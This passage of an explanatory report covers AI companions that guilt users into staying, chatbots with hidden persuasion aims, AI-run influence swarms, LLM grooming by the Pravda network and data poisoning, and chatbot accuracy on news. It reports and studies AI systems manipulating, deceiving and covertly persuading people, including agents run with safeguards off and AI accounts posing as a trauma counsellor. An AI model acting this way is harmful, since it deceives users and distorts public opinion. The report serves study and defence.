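Sycophancy can arise by accident, but companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a more direct reason to hold on to users because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six such apps respond when a user says goodbye. They used GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or another emotional tactic to delay the exit, ranging from 13.5 percent in Chai to 59 percent in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used these tactics.

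The audit shows that the replies are common, but not that anyone planned them. Some apps let users create their own characters, so a possessive reply may only reflect how a user wrote the character. Still, Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid such replies if it wants to.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each participant got one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

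| Reply to the farewell | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
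| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The abstract describes the largest effect as 14 times more engagement, which sounds more dramatic than 82 extra seconds. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it.

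The most effective reply also put hardly anyone off the app, so a company that watched only usage and cancellations would have good reason to keep it. In a further experiment, the reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

### From fixed defaults to adaptive ones

A pre-ticked box on a registration form nudges everyone in the same way, and anyone can see it and object. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for software that keeps adjusting a person's choices in response to data about them. Shen and colleagues describe hypernudges as digital experiences fitted to each user's "particular cognitive idiosyncrasies".

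Suppose an app is designed to get people to vote by post. It shows one voter a countdown to the deadline. The voter ignores it, so the app shows a list of friends who have applied, and the voter clicks. From then on, the app shows that voter messages about friends first. A neighbour who worries about queues sees photographs of them. No one at the company has to know about either voter's weakness, and an inspector has no single version of the message to examine, because different voters see different ones.

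A chatbot with a memory could work this way. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether personal information about users gives a chatbot more influence over them over time. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another group's had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and a control group's had no information about them.

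Most of the changes happened in all three groups. People's feeling of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.19 standard deviations per session, and they found it more competent and useful. Personal knowledge didn't make closeness grow faster or lead people to accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with a memory had nothing stored at that point, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

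People revealed more about themselves as the days went on, and the number of disclosures grew faster with the chatbot that remembered users. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. But every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of answering the same questions every day. It also didn't test hypernudging, because the chatbots weren't trying to steer people towards anything. It is evidence against the idea that personal data by themselves give a chatbot strong influence over someone within a week.

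### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Writing assistants can influence people who never ask for an opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side in the text it suggested as they typed. The suggestions affected both the opinions in the posts and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

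Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and the information in the suggestions could not fully explain the shift in attitudes. One possible reason is that people come to believe what they have just written, even when a machine supplied some of the words.

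The researchers in both studies slanted the assistants on purpose, so the results show what a biased assistant can do but don't measure how biased commercial ones are. The chatbot with the hidden argument about basic income had to wait for the subject to come up. A writing assistant doesn't, because someone writing about a political issue has already chosen the subject.

### Advertisements and agents that buy

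In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers. It promised that the advertisements would not influence the answers. The promise matters because users who mistake a sales pitch for advice can't discount it as they can a labelled advertisement.

Experiments show that chatbots with hidden commercial aims can influence people. One aim Shen and colleagues gave their chatbot was to convince people that paid mental health tools are better than free practices. They also describe a study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful financial choices, and were almost as effective without instructions to use psychological tricks as with them. Much of the effect may depend on secrecy. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found in *DISARM-ing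 the Hidden Puppetmaster* that people's beliefs shifted 78 percent less when live notices exposed a chatbot's tactics and hidden aim. All these chatbots were built for research, so the results are not evidence that any company sells influence over its chatbot's answers.

Personal agents go further because they can act without first persuading their user. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

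Someone who asks a chatbot for a kettle might see three and wonder about other options, but someone whose agent buys the kettle sees only the one it chose. If the agent's maker earned a commission on certain brands, the buyer would have little chance of noticing. The same applies to an agent that picks which articles its user reads about a ballot measure. This risk follows from how agents work, but so far it is not a documented practice of either company.

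### Does engagement just mean that people find it useful?

Companies can reply that people return to a product because it helps them, and this is often true. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer who ignored ratings would miss real faults. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was correct. Extra flattery may not even benefit the company, since Naveed and Fain's participants rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness.

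The defence is strongest where users can check the result. A programmer who gives a thumbs-up to working code has run it, but someone who gives one to the verdict that their sister was in the wrong has only heard what they hoped to hear. The farewell experiment suggests another check, which is to ask people why they stayed. The company would have a good case if the extra use came from enjoyment or practical help, but in that experiment it came from curiosity and irritation.

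### From private effects to a public one

Small effects on individuals could matter to the public because so many people use the same few products. OpenAI noted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failed update, that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT with a single default personality. One change to that default alters millions of conversations within days.

The effect on public opinion depends on which way users are steered. A writing assistant that favours one side pushes everyone the same way, so its effects on individual users add up to a shift in average opinion. Sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Suppose half the public rates a policy at 40 out of 100 and the other half at 60, and agreeable chatbots move each group 4 points further from the middle. The average stays at 50, so a poll that reported only the average would not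 show that the gap between the groups had grown from 20 points to 28.

Chatbots might also replace conversations in which other people would have disagreed. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group and the group whose chatbot had a memory both reported feeling less comfortable after five days about asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The group whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire did not. The study didn't track whether participants actually stopped asking other people.

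Experiments give some support to the individual steps by which agreeable answers could leave the public more divided or worse informed, but nobody has measured the whole process. Anthropic has users' conversations with Claude, but says the transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. It proposes interviewing people after they receive advice.

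## What does generative AI add to organised disinformation?

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift public opinion that hides who is behind it. One of the best-studied ran on Twitter before the 2016 US presidential election, when people still had to write the posts. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, used accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds.

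Scaling up from this sample, they estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts. But 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and 10 percent for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans, and so probably favoured Donald Trump already, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

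Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes. This doesn't prove that the campaign had no effect. The study didn't assign exposure at random, and for most measures of opinion it could rule out only relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The hidden chatbot argument about basic income shifted opinions by 0.034, which would have been too small for this study to detect. The study also covered only Twitter, and left out hacked material and any loss of faith in elections that news of the campaign may have caused.

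### Four limits that AI relaxes

Disinformation operations run by people are expensive and slow to change. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that AI can help overcome these limits. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025) provides some evidence on cost from a propaganda news site with ties to Russia that adopted generative AI in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and participants in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study covers only one site, so other changes there may explain part of the increase.

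Generative AI also makes language less of a barrier. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who gave ChatGPT instructions in Chinese and asked for comments in English, Italian and Japanese. Mistakes by older translation tools could give an operation away. One Russian-run campaign promoted a website that called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. A current language model would be unlikely to make that mistake.

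AI also makes it easier to vary the wording. A hundred accounts that paste the same complaint about postal voting look suspicious, but a model can word the complaint differently for each one. If the first batch gets little response, the model can rewrite all of them within minutes, whereas a team of writers might need days.

Generative AI makes writing cheaper, but organised campaigns still need money and staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a proposal from a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, for campaigns in Africa that would include local agents and large events. The most ambitious campaign would have cost up to $600,000 a year. The same report describes a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" that used AI models but still employed at least hundreds of people. Cheaper writing also does not help posts reach people who disagree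 with them, and in 2016 the Russian posts mostly reached people who already agreed.

### What makes a group of accounts a swarm

An AI swarm consists of many AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate, adapt to responses and need little human direction. Schroeder and colleagues list five properties:

- The accounts keep their identities and memories. An invented retired bus driver who complained about postal voting in May still remembers it in October.
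- They work towards a shared goal but vary their tone and content, so the bus driver grumbles while an invented student posts jokes.
- They adapt in real time to what people and platforms do.
- They need minimal human oversight.
- They can operate on several platforms.

Many accounts with separate personalities aren't enough. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, treats such accounts as a lesser category if people still largely direct them. At its highest level, the AI agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves. (An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions, such as operating software, without instructions for each one.)

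The accounts adapt by posting several versions of a message, recording the responses, making more of whatever did best and starting again. If each round improved the response by 5 percent, ten rounds would improve it by about 63 percent, though real gains would shrink as the easy improvements ran out. Ten rounds would take ten weeks for a team that revised its message weekly, but ten hours for a swarm that revised hourly. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms running millions of such small tests.

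The loop also improves only what it can measure. In the large British experiment, a reward model made chatbots more persuasive because researchers had surveyed people before and after each conversation. A swarm on social media gets feedback mostly from likes, shares and replies. People often reply to a post because it made them angry, so a swarm could become very good at starting arguments without changing anyone's mind about postal voting. That may be enough for an operator who only wants people to quarrel.

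### How one operator can look like a majority

People reasonably give more weight to a claim when several others make it independently. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance (odds of 1 to 10) that the local postal voting system is failing. Suppose also that a neighbour is 1.5 times as likely to complain if the system is failing as if it is working. Each independent complaint then multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten complaints multiply them by about 58, giving odds of nearly 6 to 1, or a probability of about 85 percent.

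If one operator wrote all ten complaints and would have done so regardless of the state of the post, the complaints provide no evidence, and the odds should stay at 1 to 10. A voter who believes the ten accounts belong to ten neighbours makes a large mistake, even though each step of their reasoning is sound.

Schroeder and colleagues expect false consensus to work mainly through social norms, because people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence. A voter who is happy with postal voting may keep quiet if they think everyone else opposes it. Others may repeat the complaints about it, which makes part of the consensus genuine. Fake accounts could also plant the same story in groups that normally disagree, so that it seems to have support from both left and right.

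This is plausible, but the chatbot experiments don't show how large the effect would be, because each participant talked with a single chatbot. A thousand accounts may be more convincing than one chatbot, or people may scroll past them.

### What has happened and what might

Schroeder and colleagues say they separate documented trends from projections. The documented trends include deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people) in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory studies in which language models shifted people's firmly held beliefs. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose articles seem to be written for language models to absorb, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

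The effects of swarms on democracy are projections, which the paper calls "conditional claims". Swarms might drive journalists and politicians out of public life through harassment, or spread so much doubt about courts and electoral commissions that people accept a postponed election. The paper also describes forces that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities and verified news outlets. Platforms also have a reason to act, since they lose money if fake accounts drive real users away.

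Some of the technology existed before the paper appeared in January 2026. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial influence service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe a system for producing tailored propaganda through realistic fake accounts, and the company had collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such a network. The documents are evidence of what the company was building or hoped to sell, but they don't show whether the system changed anyone's opinions.

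In September 2026, the New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described campaigns closer to a swarm. It reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used hundreds of AI agents on social media. According to US officials, the agents handled every stage, from opening the accounts to coordinating messages. The operators used freely available Chinese models and in most cases had turned off the safeguards.

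The campaigns seem to have had at least three of the five properties, since the agents coordinated, worked on several platforms and needed little human help. It is less clear whether the agents had lasting identities or learned from people's responses. The Times called the campaigns "crude".

Maor Sellek, co-founder of IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, said it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to AI agents, though only about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the *NYT* investigation. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. Sellek, who had an interest in playing down the agents' effect, described the project as defensive research and said their attempts to boost engagement had not been very successful.

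### How far real operations have reached

AI companies publish reports on the operations they find on their own services. OpenAI rates many of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform, a Category 3 operation reaches several communities on several platforms, and a Category 4 operation gets into the mainstream media. In Category 5, prominent people spread the message, and in Category 6 there is a policy response or other concrete action.

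The table lists operations that OpenAI described in 2026. One is the campaign behind the "Svetofor" website, which OpenAI described in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The last entry comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
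| Two campaigns from China about US technology policy | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank promoted from Russia | Promotional posts | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food", linked to Rybar | Posts for X and Telegram | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
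| "Trolling Stone", in defence of an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Articles and comments | Usually fewer than ten engagements per Facebook post, but some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", from Russia and aimed at Africa | Articles and posts | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers, and articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| "Dark Clark", from Russia and aimed at Latin America | Internal reports | Operators said news outlets had picked up false stories | 5 |

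The "Fish Food" figures come close to a natural experiment. A user generated seven posts with one prompt, and six X accounts each published one of them. The most-viewed post came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed from one with 827. The same model wrote all the posts at the same time, so although they weren't identical, most of the difference in views probably came from the accounts' existing audiences.

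"Dark Clark" has the highest rating of any operation OpenAI has disrupted, but AI wrote little of what it published. Its operators ran a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America who didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of the published material seemed to be these employees' own research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, but also to make fake leaked documents.

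Other companies have found operators using AI for office work. Google reported in January 2025 that influence groups used its Gemini model for research, translation and drafting, which made them more productive but gave them no fundamentally new abilities. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes how Iranian state propagandists used Claude to help write down the principles behind their campaigns and arrange the Supreme Leader's funeral.

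All these reports cover only operations that used the reporting company's models and that the company caught. The most skilful operators may avoid both those models and detection. The agents in the September investigation ran on models that anyone can download, so no AI company could ban them. Operators also have reason to exaggerate their success to their bosses, and AI companies may prefer to announce that they stopped a campaign before it did much harm.

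Counts of fake accounts are an even weaker measure of influence. The US Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 accounts in a Russian network that used AI. X found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts in 2026, about 200 of them posting against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. These figures measure how much an operator can produce, not whether anyone reads the posts or is persuaded by them.

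### The hidden accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written comments on people who hadn't agreed to take part. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted well over a thousand comments there without disclosing that AI had written them. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

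The draft *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the AI-written comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human users' comments. In one version, a second model guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts, but the personalised comments did only slightly better than generic ones. This fits the finding from survey experiments that personal data add little to persuasion.

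The comparison with human users is less impressive than it sounds, because many people on the forum write a comment in a minute, which makes the average human comment easy to beat. A delta shows only that someone acknowledged a change of mind, which may have been slight or brief. The accounts also weren't a swarm, because the researchers checked each comment before posting it.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. They objected that members had come to argue with other people and had no chance to refuse to take part, and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were using copies of old discussions from the forum, without posting there. Reddit threatened legal action.

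The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, and that society needs to know what malicious operators could do in secret. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

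The researchers were right that people behave differently when they know about a test. But the experiment on basic income shows that researchers can get consent without revealing every detail. Its participants agreed to use a chatbot that might try to persuade them, without knowing whether theirs would or on what subject. This made the experiment somewhat less realistic. The study could have tested AI arguments without inventing a trauma counsellor, which deceived people about who was advising them, sometimes on painful subjects.

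### Is there a shortage of disinformation?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier make the main case against alarm in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argue that false stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce before generative AI. Most people see few of them because they get their news from mainstream sources, while a small minority who distrust those sources see many. That minority already has more false stories than it could read, so additional ones mostly compete with each other. On this view, disinformation is limited by demand and by how many people it can reach, and AI increases only the supply.

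They apply similar reasoning to quality and personalisation. Propagandists could already have polished their stories more, but had little need to because crude ones satisfied the people who wanted them. A personalised message still has to reach its target, and even then political messages tend to have small effects.

Several cases support them. The exposure figures from 2016 show the concentration they describe, and the "Fish Food" posts did well or badly depending on who published them. A Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, posted memes and videos on several sites. In late November 2025, about a month after the campaign began, OpenAI found no video with more than four views.

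The argument is weaker where good writing can win an audience. An Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real news outlets published under invented journalists' names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). Editors evidently wanted more articles, even if readers may not have wanted more propaganda. Reddit is another example, because anyone may comment there and the people who post have asked for arguments. Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* also describes how AI tools have begun to repeat claims from fake videos to users who ask.

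Audience demand hardly matters when the aim is to silence someone. The Chinese "cyber special operations" targeted dissidents and their families, and a campaign of abuse against one person works if that person reads it. A ChatGPT user claimed that operators had filed thousands of false complaints to get X to restrict the account of one critic, Hui Bo. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints but found that X had restricted the account. AI makes such abuse easier to produce and sustain, and surveys of public opinion would not detect the harm.

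A swarm could also try to create demand by making a story look popular, so that people and recommendation algorithms pass it on. If this worked, a large enough supply would generate its own distribution, and the sceptics' distinction would no longer hold. The evidence so far suggests that it doesn't work. The "Trolling Stone" accounts commented mostly on the operation's own articles and attracted very few real people, and IntelEye's co-founder reported little success with engagement. Both attempts were fairly crude, so they don't show what a more capable swarm could do.

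The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that the use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread, and that evidence of its effects outside experiments remains limited. The agent campaigns that came to light in September suggest that such use is spreading and needs fewer people, but they do little to change the judgement about effects. For the 2016 campaign, Eady and colleagues had a record of the posts in each person's feed and repeated surveys of the same people. The company reports and news investigations on AI-run campaigns contain no comparable data.

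## How do false claims get into chatbots' own answers?

An influence operation that can't attract readers to its own websites may still reach people through a chatbot. If the chatbot's language model was trained on the operation's web pages, or finds them in a search, the chatbot can repeat their claims to people who would never have visited those sites. Chatbots also make many mistakes that no one deliberately caused.

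### Training and retrieval

Developers use programs called crawlers to collect web pages for training a model. A claim is more likely to affect the model if it appears on many of these pages. The trained model doesn't include a record of where each claim came from, so even the developer may be unable to trace a false answer to its source. The error can last until the developer replaces the model.

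State control of the press seems to influence models in this way. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders. The answers were more positive in Chinese than in English, and the same pattern held for other countries with little media freedom. But Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that models may handle false claims much better when their training data include fact-checks.

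Rickli and Knappe cite a study in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a hidden vulnerability that an attacker can exploit later. Getting a model to state a falsehood about a well-covered subject is probably harder, because the planted pages have to compete with the accurate ones.

The other path is retrieval. Many chatbots turn the user's question into a web search, fetch some of the results and give their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. A new page can affect answers as soon as the search tool finds it. *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), a BBC article, describes a search specialist who got Google to tell people he was good at building sandcastles.

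LLM grooming means publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb it in training or retrieve it when answering. In both cases the AI company's own software reads the pages, so no breach is involved.

### Data voids

Planted pages do best in data voids, which are topics that few reliable pages cover. Suppose someone asks whether a particular county clerk threw away 300 postal ballots. Thousands of reliable pages discuss postal voting, but if only a hoax site mentions this clerk, a search for the clerk's name will find the hoax. The chatbot may warn that it can't confirm the story, but it has no page that refutes it.

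NPR reports that Wack's working paper found AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This happens every day with breaking news, because rumours can appear before reporters have checked anything. Reliable sources can also become scarce when good pages disappear. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on elections, said that chatbots often cited dead links to federal pages on election security. The Trump administration had taken down many of those pages.

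### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of LLM grooming is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites run from Moscow. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing of its own. In 2024 it published 3.6 million articles, about seven a minute.

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network's most likely audience was machines. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* quotes the group's reasons, which are that the sites are awkward for people to use and copy the same stories across many addresses. The group inferred this audience from the sites' design, and a badly made propaganda site meant for people might look much the same.

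John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials at a conference that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI" (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that it worked.

Pravda's material has also spread beyond its own sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections X users attach to posts. A chatbot might be more likely to repeat a claim if it appears on Wikipedia than if it appears on an unknown news site.

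### One answer in three, or one in twenty?

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a rate of 5 percent in a separate test that April. The table also includes a later test by NPR and NewsGuard.

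| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Questions | False claims spread by Pravda | 13 on pro-Kremlin claims: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims | 30 on 15 recent claims spread by Russia, China and Iran |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim | Confirming the claim | Anything short of a clear debunking |
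| Failure rate | 33.5% | 5% | About 25% |

The first two tests took place within weeks of each other, so better models are unlikely to explain the gap. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for asking obscure questions designed to get around the chatbots' safety filters. But obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because ten of their own 13 questions were either obscure or borrowed from NewsGuard. Differences in wording, choice of chatbots and scoring probably explain the rest. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and told the chatbot to begin with yes or no. NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't tell how much each difference mattered.

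Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* does report them separately, with 33.5 percent of answers repeating the claim, 48.2 percent debunking it and 18.2 percent inconclusive. Without the scoring rules, however, nobody can check how NewsGuard classified the answers.

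Whether a chatbot's answer passes a test can depend on how it is scored. In the 2026 test, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. It replied that the claim came from the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a fake video that imitated the magazine. In the sixth paragraph, the chatbot added that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count such answers as debunking the claim, but a scorer who asked only whether the chatbot had confirmed the claim might have passed this one.

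### Do data voids explain the Pravda links?

Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers by putting the same 13 questions to each chatbot eight times, four in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 34 answers linked to a Pravda site, all in reply to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones and none to the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they lack better sources. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links would have turned up across all kinds of questions.

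Their figures also suggest that data voids are only part of the explanation. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links and Grok the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. All four chatbots faced the same gaps in coverage, so how each one searches and filters the web must matter too. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, yet it never linked to Pravda. Its errors had some other cause, perhaps other web pages, its training data or fabrication.

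The study used only 13 questions, so it offers little evidence about the full range of Russian claims. It does show that a chatbot can cite a site without accepting its claims. Just four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others cautioned the reader, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the site more credit than it deserves.

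The grooming and data-void explanations can also both be true. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russian politics, argues that propaganda is most effective where reliable information is scarce. Alyukov and colleagues see little sign that Pravda aims at such gaps, because it translates everything in bulk, including stories that Western media cover heavily. But Pravda publishes millions of articles, so it will fill some of these gaps anyway.

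The 2026 test used much newer claims. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, one question was why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot rejected the premise. NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. By a similarly narrow standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Bing's failed to debunk the claim in most cases. A Google spokesperson objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

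Chatbots and search engines linked to state-aligned media at similar rates in that test. In September 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were serving content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Given the earlier results, it makes sense to check how the chatbots presented that content before counting each link as a success for Russia.

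### Ordinary questions about the news

Most people who ask a chatbot about the news aren't asking about planted claims. The largest test of ordinary news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) carried out with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

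They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim, which affected 31 percent. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20 percent, so the 45 percent figure doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were false. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, with serious sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, three times ChatGPT's rate.

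The test may have made sourcing harder because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users seldom make. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as fact. The source was a respected broadcaster, and nobody had planted false material for the chatbot to find.

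Answers about fast-moving stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The only comparison over time comes from the BBC's own questions, where the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in its first study to 37 percent. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Developers have since replaced the models tested.

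### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Several groups tested chatbots on American elections in 2026, and their results varied widely. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, published the most alarming figures, which appear in Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Test | Questions | Answers with wrong or outdated information |
|---|---|---|
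| States United, January–February 2026 | Basic voting questions in three states | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting questions in ten states | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
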